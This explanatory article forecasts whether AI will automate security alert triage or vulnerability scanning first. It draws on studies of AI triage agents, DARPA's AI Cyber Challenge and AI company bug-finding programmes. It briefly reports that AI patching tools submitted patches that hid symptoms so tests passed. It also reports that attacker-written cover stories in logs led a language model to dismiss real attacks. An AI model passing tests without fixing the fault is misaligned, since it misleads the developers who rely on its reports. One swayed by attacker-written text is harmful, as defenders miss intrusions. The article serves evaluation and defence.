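# Which Cybersecurity Work Will Be Automated First? Forecasts for Threat Monitoring and Automated Scanning over the Next Decade

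## What are threat monitoring and automated scanning, and when does either count as automated?

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and the data on them from people who have no right to read, change or destroy them. Two parts of that work rely especially heavily on software. Threat monitoring means collecting records of activity on systems and networks, spotting signs of attack, investigating them and deciding on a response. Automated scanning means searching systems or code by machine for weaknesses that intruders could use, from known flaws in installed software to flaws that nobody has reported.

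An organisation's security operations centre, or SOC, is the team and tools that carry out its monitoring. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker could use, such as a server still accepting its factory password. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix yet, often because the software's maker does not know about it.

People have been automating parts of threat monitoring and scanning for decades. Which one will be automated first therefore depends on what work people still do and on how a forecaster defines "automated".

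### From log record to response

Threat monitoring is the work of examining records of events, almost all of them harmless, to find the incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing equipment, such as a login attempt or a program installing an update. It defines an incident as an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, or that breaks the law or a security policy.

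The records come from software on the network and on individual machines. *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (Radack, 2007) describes the usual layout. Sensors monitor traffic on part of a network and often sit next to the firewall at its edge. Agents each monitor one machine's logs, running programs, file changes and settings. Both send what they collect to central servers, and people read the results at a console.

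Security information and event management (SIEM) software then gathers these records, and the logs of many other products, in one place. Several of the obstacles described in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) are tedious. One product labels the origin of a connection "src_ip" while another labels it "sourceAddress", and clocks run in different time zones. If an organisation has connected only ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that manage its user accounts, it cannot see events on the other two through the SIEM, and no later step can recover events that were never recorded.

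The next step is detection, which has two main methods. LIMSWiki's *Intrusion detection system* defines signature-based detection as recognising bad patterns, and anomaly-based detection as measuring departures from a model of good traffic. Suricata, a signature-based intrusion detection system common in SOCs, compares network traffic with large sets of rules that experts write and keep up to date. A rule catches only the kind of activity its author anticipated. Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack, so it can flag a new one, but it also flags harmless activity that is unusual, such as an accountant working on a public holiday. Some attackers avoid signatures by using the organisation's own administrative tools, which security staff call "living off the land", and can then be detected only by how they use those tools. When the software finds a match or a large enough departure,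 it generates an alert, a notice that something may need attention.

The number of alerts largely determines how a security operations centre (SOC) works. In a chapter on defence in Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, writes that a single intrusion detection installation can produce millions of alerts a day. Filters discard the patterns that staff already know to be uninteresting, and analysts look at the small remainder.

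Alert triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to dismiss and those to investigate. An analyst might check whether the machine matters, whether the employee is travelling, or whether the same alert fired last week for a mundane reason. Many alerts are false positives, meaning harmless or wrong, partly because real attacks are so rare among events. Rules that are too strict produce "alert fatigue", in which people who have dismissed false alarms all day miss the real one or get to it late. The Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that overly lax rules produce no alerts during a real attack, and that a team may come to rely on that silence.

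An alert that survives triage leads to an investigation. NIST advises responders to reconstruct the sequence of events, work out which machines the attacker reached and find the root cause. They also have to estimate the incident's size, which NIST considers one of the hardest parts of the job. They should prioritize incidents by the importance of the machine, the data on it and the stage of the attack, rather than handle them in order of arrival. Much of the knowledge needed for this work is not recorded in any log. Tammet gives the example of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia, when defenders worked closely with the country's main telecommunications operators and relied on informal networks of people who already knew one another.

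Response can mean isolating a machine, blocking traffic or cancelling a stolen password. Software for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) can do all of these from a playbook, a list of actions that staff write in advance for a given kind of event. This makes the response faster, and TNO (2025), the Dutch applied research organisation, observes that attacks now run at machine speed while the response mostly runs at human speed. But a badly configured playbook can treat ordinary behaviour as an attack and cut off a service that people need. Acting fast is also sometimes a mistake, because the team would learn more by watching the intruder for a while. And an organisation's leaders may reserve the right to decide whether to shut down a critical service.

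The Australian agency and its partners make a strong forecast when they write that a SOAR platform "will never replace human incident responders". The difficulties they describe, such as misfiring playbooks and the need for constant tuning by skilled staff, are good reasons for caution with 2025 products but weaker evidence about 2036.

### From a list of machines to a fix

Scanning begins with an inventory of the machines to check. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes two ways to build one. Passive discovery monitors network traffic and records which machines take part. It disturbs nothing, but it takes time and misses any machine that sends or receives no traffic while it runs. Active discovery sends messages to possible addresses and records which ones respond. It is faster, but it misses machines that are switched off or behind a firewall,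 and it can crash fragile old equipment.

The scanner then works out what each machine is running. A machine accepts connections on numbered ports, and many port numbers are conventionally used for a particular service, so an open port 80 is a sign of a web server. To check, the scanner exchanges messages with the service and compares the replies with those of known programs. Network mappers such as nmap automate this work.

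A vulnerability scanner goes one step further and matches the operating systems and programs it finds against a database of known vulnerabilities. It reports outdated versions, missing patches and bad settings. Like a set of intrusion rules, it is limited to what is already known, so it cannot report a flaw missing from its database. It also reports flaws that do not exist, at a rate NIST calls high.

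A scanner's risk ratings also need correcting. In an example from NIST, a scanner rates a file server as a moderate risk because the server sends passwords without encryption. If the server offers public files to anonymous visitors, nobody uses a password and the real risk may be much lower. Scanners can also understate risk because they rate each flaw on its own, so several flaws rated "low" can add up to a serious opening that the scanner's report doesn't mention.

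Finding flaws that nobody has catalogued requires a different kind of search, usually of the code itself. Fuzzing, a long-standing technique, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and records which ones make it crash. Static analysis examines the code without running it and flags constructions that often go wrong. Both techniques need some test for what counts as a fault. A crash is unambiguous, but a program that shows one customer another customer's invoices may run without errors, and a tool can recognise that fault only if it has some description of what the program is meant to do.

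A finding is only a potential vulnerability until it is confirmed. In its bulletin on the testing guide, NIST (2008) separates techniques that identify potential vulnerabilities from those that validate them, such as penetration testing, an authorised attack on one's own systems. Confirmation matters because a version number can match an entry in the database even though the supplier has already repaired that particular copy.

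The next step is to fix the flaw. Some scanners can correct bad settings on a machine automatically, but a flaw in code needs a patch. The people who write the patch have to check that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. The people who run the software, often in another organisation, then have to install it, which may be delayed if, for example, a hospital server cannot restart before the weekend.

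Machines have done the whole sequence without people at least once, under special conditions. In August 2016, in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, seven automated systems spent nearly twelve hours searching software for flaws, patching their own copies and looking for weaknesses in their opponents' copies. The organisers had written the software for the contest and cut the network off from the outside world, so a bad patch could cost a team points but could not affect any customers.

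The two jobs overlap in practice. SOC staff run scanners alongside their detection tools, and knowing that a server has an unpatched flaw helps an analyst judge an alert about that server. Scanning can also interfere with monitoring, since an active scan of a company's own network can set off its intrusion alerts.

### The part that machines already do

Vendors were selling network intrusion detection systems in the late 1990s. NIST published guidance on them in 2001, and *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007) replaced it. Radack's summary of the guide defines an intrusion detection system as "software that automates the intrusion detection process". Taken at face value, that definition means monitoring was automated before most of today's analysts started work.

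Automated scanning has a similar history. NIST wrote in 2008 that port scanning was "highly automated but interpretation of the scanned data is not". It also described vulnerability scanning as highly automated, but said that interpreting the results took a high degree of human involvement. Software did the matching, and a person with expertise in networks and operating systems worked out what the matches meant.

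A forecast for the next decade is therefore about whether software will take over the judgements that people still make. In threat monitoring, people judge whether an anomaly has an innocent explanation, how far an intruder has got, and whether stopping the intruder is worth taking the payment system offline for an hour. In scanning, they judge whether a reported flaw is real, how much it matters on this network, and what to repair first.

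Upkeep also takes judgement. People write the rules, adjust the thresholds and add new servers. Tammet describes research on models that learn from an analyst which alerts are interesting. Their performance fell significantly within a few months because network traffic and attacks had changed, so the models needed regular retraining. A SOC that adopted such a model would spend less time sorting alerts but some extra time maintaining it, so counting only the alerts that software handles would overstate the time saved.

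### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Writers on the subject often sort machines into "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, sets out the usual meanings in another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga. "Automatic" refers to a simple device with preset responses. "Automated" may mean the same, or may refer to a system that follows more complex rules, such as a telephone support line that can handle a limited range of queries. Authors disagree about how "autonomous" systems go beyond that. Some say the system must adapt its own behaviour, others that it must pass some threshold of complexity, and others that it must be independent of its operator.

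McFarland does not think the sorting works, because he sees autonomy as a matter of degree. He defines it as a system's ability to do its assigned task with less human interaction than a manual system would need. A thermostat has a little autonomy. A firewall, which passes or blocks traffic according to fixed requirements, has more. An intrusion prevention system may have still more, since it can assess whether activity is malicious, reconfigure the firewall to block it and strip infected attachments from email without a human operator.

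He adds that autonomy belongs to particular functions, and that one system can have a lot of it in one function and very little in another. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, lists anti-lock brakes and air bags among the autonomous or automated functions of vehicles that people still drive. Software in a SOC can similarly collect logs and raise alerts by itself, suggest a verdict on each alert, and wait for a person before it isolates a server.

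Even within a single function, software and analysts can divide the work in several ways. If a laptop shows signs of infection, the software might list the possible actions and leave the choice to an analyst, or it might recommend one. It might also begin to isolate the laptop and give the analyst a minute to stop it, or isolate the laptop and report afterwards. Vendors could sell any of these as automated response, but the analyst's working day would be quite different under each.

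In McFarland's view, humans still have control in all of this, but they exercise it earlier. A manager who approves a playbook for isolating laptops has already decided which laptops to isolate and on what evidence. The claim that no person approves each decision is therefore much weaker than the claim that no person is responsible.

Tammet accepts that autonomy lies on a continuum but objects to one marker McFarland suggests, that people tend to call a system autonomous when they cannot foresee the exact steps it will take. Tammet replies that nearly every non-trivial automated system is unpredictable in this way, because all of them contain bugs and meet data that nobody predicted. In his stronger sense, autonomy means fully replacing a human specialist, which he thought in 2021 might be harder than building a fully self-driving car.

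Replacement is closer to what people want to know about work, but it is a very blunt test. A system that correctly handled 95 of every 100 alerts would fail it, as would one that handled none. McFarland's approach can distinguish the two if the forecaster specifies the function and the point at which a person has to approve.

### Three dates for one prediction

A task could be called automated from any of three dates. The capability date is when a system first does the task as well as a skilled person under test conditions. The adoption date is when a stated share of organisations uses such a system for the task. The unattended date is when such systems routinely do the task without a person approving each decision.

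These dates can be years apart, and evidence about one is poor evidence about another. Organisations widely adopted vulnerability scanners while still needing experts to interpret the results, so a tool's popularity does not show that it matches a skilled person. Unattended use can start early where mistakes do little harm. Tammet reports that banks and similar organisations let software block suspicious outside connections automatically, accept that it will sometimes block a legitimate one, and keep adjusting the threshold.

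Suppose someone predicts that "monitoring will be automated by 2030", and we test this against an invented example of alert triage. In 2027, a system sorts several thousand test alerts as accurately as a group of experienced analysts. By the end of 2030, 60% of organisations with a SOC use it. In most of them, an analyst confirms each verdict the system proposes with a click, and only 10% let it close alerts without approval. The prediction came true three years early if judged by the capability date. Judged by the adoption date, it came true if the stated share was half of organisations, but failed if it was nine in ten. It failed if judged by the unattended date, unless 10% of organisations is enough to count as routine.

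In another sense, the prediction was already true when it was made, because filters that discard uninteresting alerts by the million are doing triage, and nobody approves each deletion. A forecaster therefore has to mean the alerts that still reach a person, and has to say whether automating triage is enough if analysts still handle investigation and response. One version that could be scored is that by the end of 2030, in at least half of organisations with a SOC, software will close most alerts of the kind that reached an analyst in 2026, without a person approving each closure.

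## Why might scanning be easier to automate than monitoring?

The main argument for expecting scanning to be automated first is that its results are often easier to verify. Software that searches code for flaws can often run the program, make it fail and record the input that caused the failure. Software that closes alerts without approval has to be right about alerts that nobody will look at again. People also argue that few events are attacks, that networks keep changing, that judging an alert takes local knowledge, and that a wrong response does more damage than a wrong report. Some of these arguments are much stronger than others, and there is a respectable case that monitoring will be automated first.

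### Checking an answer

Suppose a fuzzer reports that an image file crashes a photo viewer. Anyone with a copy of the viewer can check this by opening the file. If the viewer doesn't crash, the report was wrong and the tool can discard it. A crash confirms that the fault exists, though a person may still have to work out whether an attacker could use it.

This helps automation because the tool can discard its own mistakes before they waste anyone's time, and developers can train a model by rewarding the attempts that work.

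Alerts rarely come with such a test. Suppose an employee's account downloads 4,000 files at midnight. The user might be a thief with a stolen password or an employee with a deadline. Repeating the download would show only that it is possible, not who did it or why. That information may be in a calendar, a contract or somebody's memory.

SOC staff call an alert a benign trigger when it correctly reports what happened but legitimate behaviour explains the event. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic report that practitioners attribute most of their so-called false positives to benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues give the example of an alert about an outdated version of Java that the organisation knowingly keeps because an old system needs it. Whether that alert counts as a true or false positive depends on the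 definition, which makes it difficult to label for training a classifier.

It is also hard to prove that an alert is harmless. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave AI agents 1,247 alerts and let them search the surrounding logs for evidence. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the alerts that came from real attacks. The agents often treated an empty result as grounds for closing the alert, even though it shows only that one search found nothing.

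A scanner can miss flaws without anyone noticing, just as a SOC can miss attacks. A crash during fuzzing proves that a flaw exists, but a week without a crash doesn't prove that there are none. So the argument that scanning is easier to automate because its results are easier to check is strong if "automated" means that software reports flaws correctly without help, but much weaker if it means that nobody needs to look at the code again.

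### Rare attacks and many alarms

The classic argument about rarity comes from Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Axelsson, a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagined a small installation with a couple of dozen users that might generate 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious.

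Suppose a detector flags 99% of the malicious records and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a day it produces:

- 20 × 0.99 = 19.8 true alarms
- 999,980 × 0.001 = about 1,000 false alarms

Only about 2% of the alarms are real (19.8 / (19.8 + 1,000)), even though the detector correctly classifies 99.9% of harmless records. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging such a detector by its accuracy while ignoring how rare attacks are.

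In general, if b is the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Half of the alarms are real when the two terms in the denominator are equal, so f = bd / (1 − b). Here the false-positive rate would have to be 0.00002 × 0.99 / 0.99998, or about 1 in 50,000, which is fifty times lower than 0.1%. For nine alarms in ten to be real, it would have to be about 1 in 450,000. Better detection hardly helps, because even if a detector caught every malicious record, about 98% of its alarms would still be false at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

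Axelsson suggested a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, if a detector catches 70% of malicious records, 58% of its alarms are real. He doubted that even detectors built on known patterns could achieve that rate. He also didn't expect the problem to ease in later years, because faster computers would produce more records and intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly.

Real alerts can be even more lopsided. Yang and colleagues studied 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, whose SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. They tied 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers. The centre runs an open research network that anyone can try to connect to, so its mix is probably unusual. With this mix, a SOC that counted failed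 attacks as real would have thousands of times more "true" alerts than one that didn't.

Analysts can read only so many alerts, so a detector's usefulness depends on what it finds within that limit. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's network and found that signatures caught 73% of attacks but produced 4,640 false positives a day. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, they caught 1%.

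Triage doesn't necessarily need people, even if better detection rules can't remove the flood of false alerts, as *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) claims. That claim seems right about a single rule. Axelsson's calculation is about one detector that judges each record once, but an investigator collects more evidence, and evidence multiplies the odds that a record is malicious. Before the alarm, those odds are about 1 to 50,000. The alarm is 990 times as likely for a malicious record as for a harmless one (99% against 0.1%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 50. If the investigator then finds something 50 times as common in attacks as in false alarms, the odds are even. A second, independent finding of the same strength makes them 50 to 1.

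Software could take a second look at an alert as well as a person could, but only if it can find evidence that is really new, which is often hard. A nightly backup that looks like data theft in the network logs may also look like theft in the server's logs, and then the second look adds very little.

Canale's simulation uses a language model to recheck alerts. The model removed 90% of the false positives it checked, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks. If we apply those rates to Axelsson's example and treat each malicious record as a separate attack, the 1,000 false alarms fall to 100 and the 20 true ones to between 11 and 14. The share of real alarms rises from 2% to between 10% and 12%, but six to nine attacks are lost from the queue.

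Flaws are rare in code too, and a scanner might flag 1,000 possible flaws to find 20 real ones. But if it can reproduce those 20, it can drop the other 980 without human review. Rarity is therefore a bigger problem for monitoring mainly because alerts are harder to check, so it is not really a separate argument.

### Networks that keep changing

Tammet observed in 2021, before language models reached SOCs, that models trained on an analyst's choices lose accuracy within a few months. Newer systems have a similar problem. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own triage instructions from a company's past alerts and revises them until it misses none of the real threats in those alerts. For each of four kinds of alert, the agent learned from 100 alerts and was then tested on 150 later ones.

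The worst result was for alerts about programs that read Windows login credentials from memory, where the agent's accuracy fell from 0.907 to 0.537. In the later period, it was no more accurate than the same language model without any local instructions. The same detection rule produced nearly all the alerts in both periods, but the company had installed new software, and 87.7% of the harmless alerts in the later period came from programs the agent had never seen. It correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs and only 47.4% of those from unfamiliar ones.

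Some of that fall is overfitting, since 0.907 is the agent's score on the alerts it had learned from. The errors behind the fall were also the safer kind, because the agent still escalated every real threat and only sent people more harmless alerts. But on alerts about suspicious programs running on individual machines, it began to miss about one real threat in five. Accuracy on those alerts hardly changed, so a SOC that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the missed threats.

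The correct response to an alert can change even when the alert stays the same. In an example from Chen and colleagues, analysts must escalate alerts about connections to a malicious address until the firewall blocks that address, after which they can dismiss the same alerts. A model that still applies the old decision will then handle these alerts incorrectly.

Retraining, the obvious remedy, can introduce new errors. In *STRAL*, Ndichu, Ozawa and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed alert classifier with one that updated itself as new alerts arrived. On one large set of network alerts, updating raised the share of important alerts caught from 36% to 40%, but the updated classifier lost 40% of the original's detections while gaining 3,000 others, and its false positives rose by 151%. A more cautious version, which tested each update against older examples, preserved the original's decisions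 but required 3,550 labels, which analysts would have to supply in a working SOC. On two much smaller sets, updating removed a few false positives without losing any detections.

Attackers also change. Canale's complete system found about 60% of simulated attacks when their kind had been available during tuning, but 17% when Canale had held that kind back.

Code changes too, but a scanner is much easier to keep current. When a supplier adds a new vulnerability to its database, every customer's scanner can look for it the next day. No supplier can send out a similar update covering the harmless activity at one particular company. And a test that reproduces a crash runs on today's code, so earlier changes to the code don't matter. This seems to be a good reason to expect scanning to be automated first, though it bears more on the unattended date than the capability date, because a triage system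 could match a skilled analyst in a test and still need that analyst's help to keep performing well.

### What only the organisation knows

The right verdict on an alert can depend on which machines matter, what the business is doing that week and how much risk its managers accept, none of which a general model can learn from public text. The labels in Chen and colleagues' study were one company's decisions, and Chen and colleagues accept that two analysts may legitimately label the same alert differently.

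Software can use some of the local knowledge that analysts rely on to judge alerts. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from its own records. In one case, an internal machine had scanned the network and set off 15 alerts. The machine was the company's own vulnerability scanner, doing its scheduled work. Knowing this makes the alerts trivial, but they would otherwise deserve attention. The company's asset database identified the machine, so software with access to the database could have found the answer too. Local knowledge is a barrier to automation where nobody has written it down or where the tool can't read it, and organisations can fix at least some of that.

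Scanning needs local knowledge at a later stage than monitoring does. A flaw in a widely used library is the same everywhere, so one tool can find it for everybody. How urgent the flaw is depends on the network, as in NIST's example of the file server that sends unencrypted passwords nobody uses. This argument supports automating the search for flaws, but not the decision about which to fix first.

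### The price of a wrong action

Axelsson cites proposals from 1988 for intrusion detection systems that people could trust to respond unsupervised. The cost of mistakes is an obvious obstacle. If 2% of alarms are real and software isolates a machine after every alarm, it makes about 50 wrong isolations for each right one. If each wrongly isolated laptop costs $50 in lost work, the mistakes cost $2,500 for each intrusion stopped, which many companies would happily pay. If wrongly isolating a payment server costs $50,000, the same accuracy costs $2.5 million per intrusion, and most companies would rather wait for a person to respond.

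So the harm from errors rules out automating particular actions on particular machines, not unattended monitoring in general. Like the banks that Tammet describes, the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied already automates actions that do little harm if they are mistaken. Since 2020, a router there has responded to some alerts automatically, for instance by blocking the addresses behind them.

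Errors in closing alerts can be worse, even though closing an alert looks like an even milder action. Chen and colleagues write that a false positive left open only sits in the queue, while a missed threat may be an intrusion in progress. The mistakes are also hard to find afterwards. If one in 10,000 closed alerts were a real attack, and analysts rechecked 100 closed alerts at random each day, they would find such a mistake about once every 100 days. At that rate, it could take years to learn whether a new system was better than the old one.

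A scanner's wrong report usually wastes some of a developer's time, but active scans and bad patches can also break things. The argument that scanning mistakes do less harm therefore supports automating advice before action in both jobs. It is the weakest argument for automating scanning first, unless we compare finding flaws with responding to attacks and leave out fixing the flaws.

### Sommer and Paxson's five reasons

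In 2010, the network security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so badly at finding attacks in network traffic. Researchers had published plenty of anomaly detectors, but few organisations used them. Meanwhile, machine learning was doing well at recommending products and filtering spam. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, gives five reasons:

1. **Errors are expensive.** A bad book recommendation costs a shop very little. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed attack can be a disaster.
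2. **Training data is scarce.** A classifier learns best from many examples of each class, but nobody has examples of attacks that haven't happened yet.
3. **There is a "semantic gap" between a result and its meaning.** The detector reports that something is unusual, and the operator needs to know whether it is bad.
4. **Normal traffic varies enormously**, even within one network, so it is hard to say what "normal" is.
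5. **Sound evaluation is difficult.** Organisations are reluctant to share private traffic, and the public datasets were old and artificial.

Their underlying point was that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has seen before than at finding something new.

Language models narrow the semantic gap more than other methods do. An agent can look up the account and machine behind an odd login, then write a paragraph on what probably happened and cite the supporting records. The paragraph can be wrong, as the empty searches in Tsegai and colleagues' study show, but an analyst can read it and disagree, which is hard to do with an anomaly score of 0.93.

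Language models also reduce the problem of training data, though only partly. They have already been trained on manuals, log formats and accounts of past attacks, but they lack knowledge of the particular organization. Without local instructions, Chen and colleagues' model had an accuracy of 0.217 on the earlier set of credential alerts, because it escalated nearly everything. Language models also handle only some of the variability. They can cope with two products that use different names for the same field, but their training data can't include the fact that the company installed new software last week.

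The harm from errors has hardly changed, and language models introduce a new kind. Attackers can influence some of the text in logs, and Canale found that cover stories in that text made the model erase more attacks.

Evaluation is still a serious problem, as Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark illustrates. Its alerts come from a single four-day scenario in a public dataset. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two web-server rules that produced no harmless alerts. Escalating every alert from those two rules and dismissing the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms and no AI. The best agent caught 96.9%. The agents didn't know about this pattern, so the comparison between them is still informative, but a high score is poor evidence of how an agent would perform in a SOC where the same rule fires on both attacks and ordinary work.

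### The case for monitoring first

Monitoring might instead be automated first, because it involves a huge number of small, similar decisions. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, three rules generated 981 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, and the most common of them fired whenever somebody successfully logged in to their email. People usually automate dull, expensive work like this first. Security Magazine's *90% of SOC analysts believe current threat detection tools are effective* (2023) reports an estimate by the security company Vectra AI that manual alert triage costs US organisations $3.3 billion a year. Vectra sells threat detection, so the figure may be too high, but even a third of it would be a large market.

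Monitoring also produces data to learn from, because analysts create a labelled example each time they close or escalate an alert. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on triage with several cooperating agents, describes an earlier system called AACT that imitates analysts' decisions, closes benign alerts by itself and rarely misses a threat. The paper adds that such statistical models can be brittle when patterns are new, and that they need large histories which somebody has to keep up to date.

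Analysts' past decisions are also flawed training data. In Moosmann and colleagues' study, 83% of decisions were correct, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. A system that copied those analysts perfectly would be wrong in about one case in six. If it also learned from their explanations, it would learn a lot of faulty reasoning that led to the right verdict by luck. The study's twelve analysts and six hand-picked cases are too few to estimate error rates for SOCs in general, but they do show that a large set of past decisions can contain many errors.

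The other argument for the opposite view is that scanning for new flaws long seemed to need creativity, because somebody has to imagine a use of the software that its designers didn't. Scanning also runs into the test-oracle problem. A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a program's behaviour is correct. A crash can serve as one, since it shows that something went wrong. But if an online shop lets a customer apply the same discount code twice, only the shop knows whether that is a flaw or a deliberate promotion. Mathematical methods can prove that a program meets its specification, but people have to write the specification, and the proof won't cover discount codes if they forgot to include them.

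For flaws like this, scanning has the same difficulty as alert triage. Everyone agrees on what happened, but someone has to decide whether it is acceptable to the organisation. The opening argument about checking therefore applies well to crashes and memory errors, but much less well to flaws in a program's business rules.

Language models weaken this objection somewhat. Documentation, comments and existing tests often contain strong hints about what a program should do, and a model can use them to draft the missing oracle, though it will sometimes be wrong. Creativity matters less where checking is easy, because a tool that can test its own output can try a thousand bad candidates for each good one. Fuzzers found flaws this way for years without any creative reasoning.

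The two cases also concern different dates, when companies adopt a tool and when they let it work without human approval. Monitoring could well be adopted first, because the amount of repetitive work gives companies a reason to buy triage tools. A SOC with 50,000 alerts a day could use a tool that sorted them, even if analysts still had to approve every closure. To drop the approval, its managers would need evidence that the tool almost never closes a real attack, and that evidence accumulates slowly because real attacks are so rare. A scanner that can demonstrate each flaw it reports includes evidence in the report that the flaw is real.

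## How far has scanning been automated?

By late 2026, software could find new flaws in code much faster than people could check and fix them. The most controlled evidence comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which tested fully automated systems on every step from finding flaws to patching them. Like the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, it was a contest between machines, but it used real open-source software. AI companies have since run much larger searches, but their results are harder to interpret.

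### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the contest in 2023, and seven reached the final in August 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct what happened from the organisers' records and the teams' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they know the systems well but aren't neutral.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in 24 open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. The systems then ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

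Depending on the task, a system had to search a whole project or examine a recent change to the code. It earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. It could also earn points by judging whether a static analysis tool's warning was genuine, and by linking the inputs, patches and warnings for the same flaw. Wrong submissions lowered the score.

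Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams had patched 12.

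DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines as the cost per successful submission. Several submissions could concern the same flaw, so $152 is not necessarily the cost of finding and fixing one flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws and DARPA's 18 real ones gives about $5,000 per distinct flaw. A single system would probably cost less, because seven teams paid separately to find many of the same flaws.

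Older techniques account for some of this success. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without any language model, on the same 63 flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone did not, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to language models. In 15 of those 22 cases, the system was examining a recent code change, which narrowed the search.

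The results for patching are weaker. Zhang and colleagues also gave the flaws to two simpler AI tools and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic tests. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some rejected patches hid the symptom, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing the cause. Another stopped a crash in an image library but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours. The two highest-scoring teams did better, but 16% to 21% of their patches were still wrong.

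The systems also had trouble judging warnings without an input that triggered the reported flaw. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's opinion judged 10 and 9 of the 13 warnings correctly. Calling every warning genuine would have been correct for 8. Thirteen cases are too few to prove much, but the results fit the argument that scanning is easiest to automate where a test can show whether the answer is right.

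Three of the seven systems had severe outages, which Zhang and colleagues blame for most of the gap in scores. Two of them probably failed when Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. In ordinary use an engineer would restart the system, but the contest rules did not allow that.

The contest was also easier than ordinary scanning in that every scored project came with harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to the software. The organisers excluded five projects that had none from the scoring. Outside the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $10,000 per project to find and fix flaws in important software, and they had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

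### What the AI companies searched and found

Google started earlier with Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found a memory error in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and that SQLite's developers had fixed it before it reached an official release. The researchers had shown the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for related flaws, a task much like the contest tasks on which language models later did best. In August 2025, Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that the agent had found and reproduced in open-source software without help. A human expert checked the reports before Google sent them.

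Anthropic's searches have been far larger. In April 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release because of the risk of misuse. About 50 partners searched their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

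Outsiders can't check most of these figures. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can find and fix flaws in their own products without any of it appearing in Anthropic's public records.

Anthropic's own search of open-source projects is easier to follow. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for the year to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
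| --- | --- |
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's own code | 629 |

Maintainers are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to them without an outside check, so the reports at each stage in the table aren't simply a subset of those at the stage before.

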